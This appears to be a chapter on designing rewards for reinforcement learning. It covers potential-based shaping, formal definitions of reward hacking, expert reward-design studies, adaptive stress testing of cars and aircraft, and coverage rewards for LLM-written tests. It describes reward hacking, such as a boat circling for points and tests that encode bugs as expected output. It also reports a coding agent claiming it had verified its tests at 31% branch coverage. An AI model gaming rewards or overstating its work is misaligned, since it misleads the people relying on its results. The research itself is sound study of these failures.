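Many reinforcement learning algorithms store a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the return from taking that action and then acting well. Training starts from arbitrary Q-values and corrects them with experience. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that shaping has the same effect as starting with different Q-values.

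He compares two learners. One receives shaping rewards, and the other instead starts with Q-values that are higher by Φ(s) in every state s. Suppose both learners have the same experience, moving from s to s′ and receiving a reward r from the task. Each learner corrects its Q-value in proportion to the gap between what it expected and what it observed. The shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first learner's gap. The second learner's gap increases by the same amount, because its discounted estimate for s′ is higher by γΦ(s′) and its estimate for s is higher by Φ(s). Both learners therefore make identical corrections at the first step and, by induction, at every later one.

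They also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, as most algorithms do, since adding Φ(s) to every action's value doesn't change the comparison. A potential is therefore a first guess about which states are valuable, and experience gradually overrides it. Wiewiora notes that if this guess sets the initial values too low, the time an agent needs to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. The growth is only polynomial if the initial values are optimistic and the environment is deterministic.

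A similar result holds for a language model trained with a policy-gradient method, even though it has no table of Q-values. If the terminal potential is zero, the shaping rewards from step t onward add up to −Φ(s_t), so the return changes from G_t to G_t − Φ(s_t). The potential therefore acts as a baseline that doesn't depend on the action, and subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged.

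If group-normalised training scores each answer by the sum of its rewards, potential-based shaping has no effect. Every answer in the group starts from the same prompt, so shaping changes every total by the same −Φ(s₀), which the normalisation cancels. Eight failures still produce no update, however much their coverage differs. For the added rewards to help, the designer has to credit each step separately with the rewards that follow it, or let the agent keep some of the added rewards at the end. If the agent keeps the rewards for coverage, eight failures with different coverage do produce an update, but that update pushes the model towards higher coverage, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy under the shaped rewards is also best for the original goal.

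### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem is about which policies are best, but training may stop long before it reaches one of them. Müller and Kudenko demonstrate this with what should be an ideal potential, the true value of each state under the best policy. With this potential, a best action earns a shaped reward of zero and any other action earns less. They trained agents to cross a 25-by-25 grid from one corner to the opposite corner, with a reward only for arriving. When all the Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the agents failed to settle on a good route within 100,000 training steps. Starting at 0 worked quickly but took much longer to become stable, and starting at 0.01 avoided that delay.

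If the agent's initial estimates are too high, every action turns out worse than expected, and the agent has to try them all before it can recognise the good ones. If the estimates are too low, the first action it tries may look better than the untried ones even when it is poor, so the agent keeps repeating it.

Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state so that the potential matches the initial estimates. This doesn't change the best policy, because the potential is still zero at the end. However, the last step's reward has the whole constant subtracted from it, which can make ending the episode seem very attractive or unattractive, whatever the outcome. They warn that the method is less suitable for short episodes and for tasks where the way an episode ends matters. Both conditions apply to many test generators, since unit tests are short and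 are written for their results.

They also show that a potential that varies continuously can penalise small improvements. With a positive potential, the shaping reward is negative whenever the potential rises by less than (1 − γ)/γ times its current value. For example, if the potential is again twice the coverage, but γ is now 0.99, an agent that has covered 90% of a 1,000-line program and then covers nine new lines raises the potential from 1.8 to 1.818. Discounting reduces the second figure to just under 1.8, so the agent gets a slightly negative reward for covering new code. The best policy stays the same, but early in training such a reward can steer the agent away from useful actions.

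Choosing a good potential also requires knowledge that the designer may not have. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) avoid this by using the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a constant η, as the potential, which therefore changes as the agent learns. They prove that in a task with a finite table of values, training still converges and the ranking of the actions in each state stays the same if η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). With γ at 0.99, the upper limit is only 0.005.

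In their tests on 40 Atari games, the method sped up training, and an η of about 2 worked best overall. The proof doesn't explain this gain, because its upper limit on η never exceeds 1, whatever the discount factor. In a game-by-game comparison, they chose the best of six non-zero values of η for each game after seeing the scores, which favours the method over the unshaped baseline. The method is also limited for test generators with very sparse rewards. Until the agent has found a fault, its value estimates contain no information about where faults are, so they can't guide it to the first one.

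Potential-based shaping can't repair a wrong original reward either, because it preserves the order of all policies, including any bad policy at the top. If the original reward is the CoastRunners score, circling in the lagoon remains better than finishing the race, whatever potential is used. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was meant to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block over. Similarly, if tests with wrong expected outputs can earn the terminal reward, shaping may only help the agent learn to write them sooner.

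### When two rewards can disagree

The shaping theorem identifies a safe way to add rewards. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* asks a more general question, whether training on one reward can ever make performance worse under another. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the reward used in training the proxy and the one the designer cares about the true reward. They write J₁ and J₂ for a policy's expected return under the two rewards. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

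$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from one policy to the other improves the proxy and harms the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats this as the canonical definition and notes that it is particularly strict. This differs from calling a task hackable, which means that its tests accept a wrong solution.

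Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the robot earns more proxy reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, at least for a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't. The robot has no reason to clean the kitchen, but any change that increases the proxy reward leaves the owner at least as well off.

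That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The proxy gives them 1 and 0.9, but to the owner they are worth 1 and 1.9. Because the proxy gives no reward for a clean kitchen, a small drop in attic cleaning is enough to put the better robot second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the set contains all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The result also holds if the set contains only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are nearly deterministic. A useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that behave differently, but this offers little protection because training a language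 model changes its probabilities continuously.

Potential-based shaping satisfies the definition because it preserves the full ranking of policies. The coverage reward that the agent keeps at the end does not satisfy it. If one policy reliably produces the first episode in the table and another reliably produces the second, the policy that finds no fault gets the higher shaped reward.

A hackable pair of rewards doesn't always lead to bad behaviour, because the definition counts any disagreement between the two, including ones that training would never encounter. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that could solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Doing so would earn a low proxy reward and a high true reward, but it isn't a problem if the agent never does it. They also cite experiments by other researchers in which optimising deliberately imperfect proxies led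 to hacking in five of nine settings. In such cases the true reward may rise along with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapse. A designer who checks a test generator only early in training could therefore see it finding more faults and wrongly conclude that the added rewards are safe.

### How experts design rewards

Designers don't always use the theory. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 people from four US research universities, all with experience in the field, design a reward for a simple task. Seventeen were PhD students, and the rest were master's students, advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher.

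The task uses a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. It is hungry whenever it didn't eat on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again, and it then has to go back to the water to drink. Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants earned $40, plus $10 if their agent was among the ten best.

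Booth and colleagues counted a reward as valid if its best policy performed as well as the best policy for the true goal. Of the 30 participants, 25 had written a reward that was valid when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 had written one that was valid when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of these experts had specified the wrong task for at least some layouts. These failures were more common on the larger of two grids (8 of 12 participants) than on the smaller one (8 of 18).

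The main cause was that participants tended to score each state on its own. In the study, 83% ranked the four states from worst to best and assigned numbers to match, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate over an episode. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which gives the agent 0.3 on almost every step, even though the ranking looks plausible. If the agent goes to eat, it gets 1 per step until thirst returns, after about ten steps on average, and then loses reward on every step back to the water.

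A designer who gives a test generator 0.3 for each draft that compiles and 1 for finding a fault makes the same mistake if the agent can submit many drafts. Four drafts that compile but find no fault earn 1.2, which is more than the reward for finding one.

Nearly all participants (97%) added shaping rewards, even though every available algorithm could learn the task from the sparse reward alone. Many also fitted their rewards too closely to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 had rejected an earlier reward that worked much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of these algorithms, one participant's rejected reward led to about 138,000 steps without hunger during training, compared with about 1,000 for the reward they submitted.

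Separate computer experiments without human designers found the same sensitivity. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for the task and ranked the rewards by how well the agents performed. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (rank correlation 0.07). A shaping reward that worked well for one test generator may therefore need to be rechecked when the training settings change, even if the programs under test stay the same.

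The study covers one small grid world, and the participants had little time to inspect what their agents had learned. But published work has similar problems. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight simple checks to rewards researchers had used to train self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them.

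## Experiments with agents that search simulators for failures

Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding the most likely way for a system to fail in a simulator. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it on prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and instructs them to climb, descend or level off. Other researchers have used it on simulated cars and on a neural network that steers a taxiing plane. The agent receives a terminal reward for causing a failure and an intermediate reward at every step, and either can misdirect its search.

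The agent controls the disturbances around the system under test, not the system itself. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) simulated a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour while a pedestrian crossed. At each step, the agent chose the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. A probability model scored these choices, giving steady walking and accurate measurements higher probabilities than sudden swerves and large errors.

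### A reward in three parts

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, write the reward as

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the system has failed} \\ -\alpha - \beta \times \text{distance} & \text{if the episode ends without a failure} \\ \log p(a) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

where p(a) is the probability of the disturbance a, and the distance measures how far the simulation was from a failure when it ended. The logarithm is close to zero for a likely disturbance and strongly negative for an unlikely one. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total reward for a path that ends in failure is the log-likelihood of the whole path. The failure with the highest total is therefore the most likely one.

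This works only if the end penalty is large enough. Suppose one path leads to a failure and has a total log-likelihood of −40, while a harmless path has −5. With an end penalty of 30, the harmless path totals −35 and scores higher than the failure. With a penalty of 100,000, it totals −100,005 and scores far lower. The two paths score the same at a penalty of 35, the difference between their log-likelihoods.

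A total of −40 is realistic. One of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found has a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, whose logarithm is −39.8. The failures in the taxiing study range from −98 to −253. Since designers can't know in advance how unlikely a failure will be, they choose very large penalties. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, list these values for three applications:

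| System under test | α | β | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller balancing a pole on a cart | 10,000 | 1,000 | from the final state to a failure |
| Car at a crosswalk | 100,000 | 10,000 | from the car to the pedestrian |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | infinite | none | none |

They print the crosswalk values with minus signs, which would turn the penalty into a reward in their formula, so the table leaves the signs out. The original crosswalk study used 10,000 and 1,000. The full aircraft study also differs from the table, because Lee and colleagues gave a fixed reward for a near-collision and otherwise subtracted the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. An infinite penalty would have penalized a near miss and a wide miss equally.

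The distance term is not potential-based, but it can be harmless because it lowers the reward only for episodes without a failure. If the agent can reliably cause a failure and α is large enough, the most likely failure still earns the highest total reward. During training, however, the term draws the pedestrian towards the car, which produces collisions sooner but may also favour collisions that the pedestrian causes.

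### What the searches found

Lee and colleagues searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft. The agent influenced how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. In 18 encounters it caused a near-collision, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. With three aircraft, it caused near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found no near-collisions.

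Some of the three-aircraft failures exposed a real flaw. The systems on board exchanged conflicting messages about which aircraft should climb and which should descend, so all three received the same instruction and converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this flaw and were working on it. Other failures were less useful, such as those in which a pilot manoeuvred sharply against an instruction before starting to obey it, or an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated vertically towards another just before they passed. Lee and colleagues consider such manoeuvres even rarer than in their model, because real pilots receive an earlier traffic alert that the simulator leaves out. The failure that is most likely under the model may therefore not be the most likely in real flight.

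The taxiing study by Julian and colleagues found a more specific weakness in a network that steers a small plane using camera images. In 400 ordinary simulated runs, the plane was never much more than a metre from the centre line after 20 seconds. The agent forced the plane off the taxiway once it could change each pixel in the images by up to 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a limit of 0.035, constantly pushing the plane left was not enough to force it off, so the agent first turned it right and then sharply left. When the researchers replayed the disturbances from other starting points, the plane reached the edge only if it crossed the centre line in a gap between the painted dashes.

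The search doesn't always find the most likely failure. With the same 0.035 limit, a search that could choose between two disturbances found a failure with a log-likelihood of −148. A search with six options, including the same two, found a less likely failure, with a log-likelihood of −250.

### When the agent takes only likely actions

If the penalty for ending an episode without a failure is small, harmless behaviour can be the best policy. A large penalty corrects this, but the agent may still learn to behave harmlessly. Without a distance term, every episode ends with the same penalty until the agent finds its first failure. Until then, rewards differ only through the likelihood of the disturbances, so training favours a pedestrian who walks normally and sensors that work. The probability of finding a first failure by chance, already low under a sparse reward, can therefore fall as training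 continues. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that a mature system fails only after a series of unlikely disturbances, so the reward at each step may lead the agent away from failures.

They tried to solve this with Go-Explore, an algorithm known for its results on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. Go-Explore keeps a collection of points it has reached. It picks one, favouring points that look valuable or that it has rarely visited. It then returns to that point by repeating the same actions and explores at random from there. Returning is possible because the simulator always responds the same way to the same disturbances.

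Koren and Kochenderfer compared Go-Explore with two algorithms from earlier work, deep reinforcement learning and Monte Carlo tree search. The first trains a neural network with a policy-gradient method. The second builds a tree of possible action sequences and spends more time on promising branches. All three ran for 100 iterations on three versions of the crosswalk.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
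| Distance term in the reward | yes | no | no |
| Pedestrian's start, from the middle of the car's lane | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Maximum length | 50 steps of 0.1 s | 50 steps of 0.1 s | 100 steps of 0.05 s |
| Deep reinforcement learning | found failures | none | none |
| Monte Carlo tree search | found failures | found failures | none |
| Go-Explore | found failures | found failures | found failures |

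In the easy version, where the most likely disturbances cause a collision, deep reinforcement learning found the most likely failures and Go-Explore found the least likely. Deep reinforcement learning found no failures without the distance term, but the pedestrian also started further away in the medium version, so comparing the easy and medium versions doesn't isolate the effect of that term. The medium and hard versions differ only in how finely they divide time, so comparing them gives clearer evidence that tree search fails when the sequence of decisions is longer. All three versions use the same simple car model at the same crosswalk.

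Once a search has found a failure, the backward algorithm can turn it into a more likely one. Training starts a few steps before the collision, where success is easy, and the starting point moves back until the agent plays the whole episode. Like the curriculum of increasingly long maths problems described earlier, this means the agent doesn't have to succeed by luck on a full-length task before it can learn. In Koren and Kochenderfer's experiments, the backward algorithm improved every failure the three algorithms had found. In the easy version, it brought the results of deep reinforcement learning and tree search close to the best possible reward.

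### From a crude simulator to an accurate one

Accurate simulators are slow, and reinforcement learning needs many runs. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) therefore searched a crude simulator first, then used the backward algorithm to adapt the failures to a more accurate one (*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*). They tested four ways the simulators might differ and counted the steps needed to find a failure.

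| What the crude simulator simplified | Accurate steps, direct search | Accurate steps, backward algorithm | Crude steps used first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each time step | 44,800 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| Precision of positions and speeds | 46,800 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| Filtering of sensor readings | 44,800 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
| The whole perception system | 135,000 | 6,330 | 100,000 |

The savings depend on steps in the crude simulator taking much less computation. In the second and third cases, the new method used more steps in total than a direct search. The first three results also come from runs that reused the policy trained in the crude simulator. Reusing the policy was the fastest option when it worked, but in some other runs it found no failures, while training a new policy did find them.

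A failure found in a crude simulator may be an artefact of its inaccuracy. The modified backward algorithm drops a candidate if it moves the starting point back five times in a row without reproducing a failure. Even in an accurate simulator, a failure shows only that a particular sequence of disturbances makes the system fail in that simulator. Engineers can replay the sequence to find out why. Whether the failure could happen on a road depends on how realistic the simulator is, and how often it would happen also depends on the probability model.

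Finding no failure is weaker evidence than finding one. Lee and colleagues note that there may be no failure to reach from that starting point, or the algorithm may have missed one. Koren and colleagues warn that the method doesn't estimate a system's total probability of failure, and that starting from failures found in a crude simulator can bias the search against failures that appear only in the accurate one.

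Simulators are better suited to comparing rewards because researchers can change the reward, keep the system and starting conditions the same, and inspect every resulting collision.

### Collisions that are not the car's fault

In the original crosswalk study, Koren and colleagues ran three scenarios and found collisions in all of them. In two, the pedestrian was to blame, so the collisions gave the car's designers no information about how to improve it. In the third, the pedestrian came quickly from beyond the kerb, and the car was at fault because it ignored anyone who was not yet in the road. The researchers suggested extending the car's sensing range. They attributed the uninformative results to counting every collision as a failure, and proposed counting only those for which the car was responsible.

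Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) applied this in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that defines when a car has responded improperly to danger. They counted a collision as a failure only if the car had behaved improperly for more than a chosen share of the episode. They trained one agent with the ordinary reward and one with the new reward, and sampled 1,000 action sequences from each. The car was not at fault in the most common type of collision found with the ordinary reward. With the new reward, it had behaved improperly at some point before every collision, and in most cases for more than a quarter of the time.

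The same rules defined the reward and measured the result, so some improvement was to be expected. But the kind of collision in the examples also changed. With the ordinary reward, a pedestrian walked into the side of a passing car, while with the new reward, sensor noise caused the car to drive into a pedestrian without stopping.

Corso and colleagues also tried to reduce repetition among the failures found. In a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians, they gave the agent an extra reward for each failure, and made it larger when the paths differed more from those of earlier failures. Because only failures earned this reward, it did not encourage harmless episodes. Each search returned 25 failures.

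| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | With the reward for difference |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian moves too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| A car drives too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| One car gets too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

With the ordinary reward, all 25 failures involved a pedestrian approaching a car that had already stopped. With the new reward, ten failures pointed to possible weaknesses in the driving, but the pedestrian still caused the other 15. A reward for difference increases variety but doesn't measure whether a failure is informative. Corso and colleagues left combining their two rewards to future work.

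Another way to handle unavoidable failures is differential stress testing, which looks for situations in which one system fails and another copes. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, in parallel simulations with the same random seeds. The agent gained reward if ACAS X had a near-collision and lost the same amount if TCAS did. The distance terms also had opposite signs, and more likely disturbances earned more reward in both simulations. TCAS served as a kind of reference solution, since a near-collision was probably avoidable if TCAS handled the situation safely. The comparison isn't exact, because the disturbances can differ once the two systems give different instructions.

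The researchers kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting situations and found 28 near-collisions, from 10 of the situations. When they swapped the roles and looked for failures of TCAS, they found 39, from 22 situations. The number of situations is probably the better measure, since paths from the same start may be almost identical. Both counts agree with other studies that found ACAS X safer overall. The researchers also found that ACAS X, which warns pilots later to avoid unnecessary alerts, can leave them too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

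*Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) replaced the likelihood term with human judgement. In its highway simulation, the agent gave nearby cars high-level commands such as "change lane" or "brake", for which no natural probability model was available. People labelled states as dangerous or safe, and a neural network learned to predict the labels. The agent earned more reward in states the network rated as dangerous. When the network was uncertain, the reward depended more on the distance to the car ahead.

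In one of two starting set-ups, the median share of time steps with unsafe driving rose to 32%, from 21% with a reward based only on distance. The researchers measured unsafe driving with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which they hadn't used in the reward, so the result is less circular than that of Corso and colleagues. A reward based on the driving system's own estimates of which states were critical made little difference. However, the method no longer favours probable failures. The agent also earns reward for each dangerous step, so it may earn more by prolonging the danger before a crash.

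### Scenario generators in 2026

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) still describes adaptive stress testing as a search for the most likely failures. Recent work on self-driving cars focuses more on whether the car could have avoided the crash.

In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) describe unrealistic, overly aggressive collisions as reward hacking. They trained an agent to drive a car on a simulated two-lane road with another car driven by the system under test. At each step, the agent earned a reward of less than 1 for being closer to the other car than a safe distance. A crash earned a bonus of 30 only if it was valid, meaning the agent had not cut in or braked too close to the other car, or accelerated into it from behind. An invalid crash brought a penalty that depended on how far the agent had violated the safe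 distance.

The size of the bonus matters here too. An episode can last 40 steps, so without discounting, an agent that stayed close throughout could in principle earn more than 30. The agent's discount factor of 0.95 limits the total value of future closeness rewards to less than 20, so an immediate valid crash is worth more, but an attempt that succeeds only half the time may not be worth more than staying close.

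An earlier agent that earned a reward for every collision found fewer valid failures than a genetic algorithm that planned its actions in advance. The agent that earned the bonus only for valid crashes found more than either. The same rules determined the bonus and the final count, so this experiment would not reveal a flaw in the rules. Humeniuk and colleagues then replayed the agent's actions from other starting positions and speeds and found 60–70% more valid failures. After removing near-duplicates, they had about 200 failures for each of two driving systems, but these fell into only about 12 patterns.

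*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for crashes that were physically avoidable but that the driving system failed to avoid. One score estimates whether any combination of braking and steering could still prevent a collision, and another estimates the risk to the car. Training increases the risk while a crash is avoidable by a set margin, and restores that margin when it becomes too small. The average collision rate was 89.3%, compared with 83.1% for the strongest of seven earlier methods, and fewer of the situations before the crash were physically impossible to escape. In a right-turn scenario, the collision rate was 12% with only the risk limit, 74% with only the physical limit, and 91% with both.

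These high rates are partly due to weak driving systems, because the three tested received only four numbers about their surroundings. In a separate left-turn test, three more capable systems crashed in 11–16% of the generated cases.

*ScenePilot* also uses potential-based shaping, because collisions provide only sparse feedback for learning the risk score. The potential rises as the cars get closer. The network learns the risk minus the potential, and the researchers then add the potential back. But the network's output can't fall below zero, so the final estimate can't be lower than the potential, even when two cars pass safely at close range. The scenario agent's reward includes this estimate, so by these formulas the agent can earn some reward just because the cars are close. The shaping theorem doesn't cover this use of the potential.

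Whether a crash was avoidable also matters when developers use the scenarios for training. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) warns that learned adversaries can create unsolvable situations, such as sudden rear-end collisions from a blind spot, and that training on these makes a driving agent worse in normal traffic. *SaFeR* (2026) restricts its generator to scenarios that a car could in theory survive. When Ruan and colleagues trained a driving system on their own scenarios, its collision rate on dangerous scenarios from unseen routes fell from 85.4% to 7.2%. Training on scenarios from the strongest earlier method reduced the rate to 13.4%, but gave better results for two types of obstacle.

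Searching without a learned reward is still a serious alternative. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) notes that low rewards for the system under test often coincide with failures, so they are a useful guide for the search. But testing only the most difficult tasks may expose no failures, and the paper recommends spreading tests evenly over the possible inputs when no one knows where the failures are.

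## Experiments that reward coverage and the form of tests

Designers can measure the coverage of almost any test that runs. Covering 41% of a program instead of 40% can earn slightly more reward, so a test generator can improve long before it finds its first fault. Designers can also score the form of a test without running it. For both kinds of reward, the question is whether tests that score higher also find faults better.

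### What coverage leaves out

Here is a correct version of the sorting function from earlier, with two tests:

```python
def sorted_copy(items):
    result = list(items)
    result.sort()
    return result

def test_runs():
    sorted_copy([3, 1, 2])

def test_checks():
    items = [3, 1, 2]
    assert sorted_copy(items) == [1, 2, 3]
    assert items == [3, 1, 2]
```

Both tests run all three lines of the function, so each has 100% coverage. Suppose someone seeds a fault by changing the function's first line to `result = items`, so it sorts the caller's list instead of a copy. The first test still passes because it checks nothing. The second test fails on its last line. Its first assertion alone would have missed the fault, because the function still returns a sorted list.

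Mutation testing automates this experiment. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on them. A test kills a mutant by failing on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. This score measures fault finding more directly than coverage, but it takes much longer to compute because the tests have to run on many mutants.

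The mutation score also has weaknesses. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) points out that some kills are accidental. If the mutant's first line were `result = None`, the next line would crash, and even the test without assertions would kill it. Some generated tests also catch and suppress the failures of their own checks. Mutation testing requires tests that pass on the original code, so it excludes any test that exposes an existing bug, as Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) explain in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*.

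### How closely coverage tracks fault finding

*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found almost no correlation between mutation score and coverage (r = 0.11 for lines and 0.10 for branches), but coverage was always close to 100%, so it had little variation to correlate with anything. Suites with more assertions tended to have slightly lower mutation scores (r = −0.27), possibly because harder classes need longer suites. Even if that is the reason, the number of assertions would be a poor reward.

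Zhao and colleagues asked 11 language models to write tests for 318 Java methods with real bugs, giving each model the buggy version in one run and the fixed version in another. They counted a bug as detected if at least one test passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one.

When the models were given the fixed code, those with higher average branch coverage detected more bugs (r = 0.86). Mutation score predicted detection equally well. Within a single model, however, the correlation between coverage and detection was typically below 0.2. When the models were given the buggy code, coverage predicted detection poorly in every comparison. One reason is that a model may write tests that treat a bug as intended behaviour. For example, one method should have treated two pieces of text as equal even if the program stored them as different types, but the buggy version returned false.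 A model given this version wrote a test asserting that the method returns false. The test executes the faulty line, but it would fail only if someone fixed the bug.

Neither correlation shows what happens when training raises one model's coverage. The comparison across models has only 13 data points, and stronger models may be better at both coverage and fault finding. Within a model, each version of a method had only one suite, so the samples differed mainly in which methods they included. To learn whether a coverage reward improves fault finding, researchers need to measure it with and without that reward.

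### A coverage reward for hardware testbenches

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CHORUS*, trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to write testbenches for chip designs. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + c & \text{if the simulator returns a valid coverage report} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where c is the coverage, between 0 and 1. Any testbench that runs therefore earns more than one that doesn't.

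Under group-normalised training, this reward mainly teaches the model to write testbenches that run, and emphasises coverage once they do. Suppose four testbenches cover 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of a design. The one with 80% gets an advantage of +1.34 and the one with 60% gets −0.45. If the first testbench fails to compile, these advantages become +0.71 and +0.44, so the update reinforces both testbenches and the gap between them is much smaller.

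For each design, the model writes several drafts, and the simulator scores them. The model then receives the draft with the lowest score, together with its error messages or coverage report, and writes several repairs. A single update uses both the drafts and the repairs. In a separate run, the model repaired the best draft instead, which left less to improve. The success rate in that run fell from 84.3% to 63.1% between updates 400 and 600, then recovered to 82.7%. There was only one run of each kind, so the drop may have been due to chance.

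Zhang and colleagues evaluated the model on 83 hardware repositories with coverage targets set by verification engineers.

| Model | Reached target on first draft | Reached target within three revisions | Mean coverage after revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model before reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 69.2% | 90.4% |
| Same model after reinforcement learning | 74.9% | 85.5% | 95.9% |
| Combined 4B model | 78.8% | 88.0% | 96.0% |
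| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 32.5% | 74.5% | 88.5% |

The combined model also learned from two other models that had received the same training from different starting points. On 156 smaller designs, DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead when it could revise its drafts, reaching the target in 92.4% of trials, compared with 89.0% for the combined model.

Some of the improvement clearly comes from better test inputs. One design, an image filter, produces useful output only after it receives nine valid pixels in a row. The model in the table's second row kept switching off the signal that marks a pixel as valid. This reset the count, and the model missed the target in all five trials. The combined model left the signal on while varying the pixels, and it reached full coverage every time.

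However, the filter could calculate every pixel wrongly without affecting the reward. Zhang and colleagues trained the model only to generate inputs and left assertions and comparisons with a reference model to future work. They reported no shortcut, but they used coverage for both the reward and the evaluation, so higher coverage without better fault finding would have looked like success. Coverage is the only goal here, so it can't outweigh a separate reward for faults, as it can when a designer uses coverage as a potential and lets the agent keep it.

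### Rewarding late gains and charging for cost

Coding agents often stop before they have tested the difficult parts of a program. In one example, Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google, reported that it had generated and verified its tests when they covered only 31% of branches. Gu, Nashid and Mesbah (2026), in *SCATE*, left the test-writing agent unchanged and trained a supervisor to direct it. In each round, the supervisor can ask for more tests, ask for more tests with help from a program-analysis tool, or stop. Its reward is

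$$r = \begin{cases} g\,m - \text{cost} & \text{if the round raises coverage} \\ -0.5 - \text{cost} & \text{if it does not} \\ 0 & \text{if the supervisor stops} \end{cases}$$

Here g is the share of the remaining uncovered code that the round covers, averaged over lines and branches. Going from 90% to 95% coverage gives g = 0.5, while going from 0 to 5% gives g = 0.05. The multiplier m starts at 1 and grows with the complexity of the newly covered code. The cost is the dollar price of running the agent.

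A round with Gemini CLI costs less than $0.10, so the fixed penalty usually matters more than the cost. If a successful round earns 0.5 before costs and every round costs $0.09, another round is worthwhile only if it has at least a 59% chance of raising coverage. Without the penalty, the threshold would be 18%.

The relative gain creates a possible shortcut, because an agent that planned ahead could earn more by covering code slowly. Raising coverage from 0 to 100% in one round gives g = 1, but reaching 50% first and 100% in a second round gives 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Gu and colleagues avoid this incentive by using a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning that chooses each action for its immediate reward.

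The supervisor was trained on 40 complex Java classes and evaluated on 80 others. The fairest comparison is with the same agent running for eight rounds without a supervisor.

| Set-up | Average rounds | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score | Cost per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt every time | 8 | 77.3% | 70.2% | 59.6% | $0.80 |
| Analysis tool every time | 8 | 74.7% | 67.5% | 58.1% | $0.57 |
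| Trained supervisor | 7.9 | 82.8% | 74.7% | 64.7% | $0.69 |

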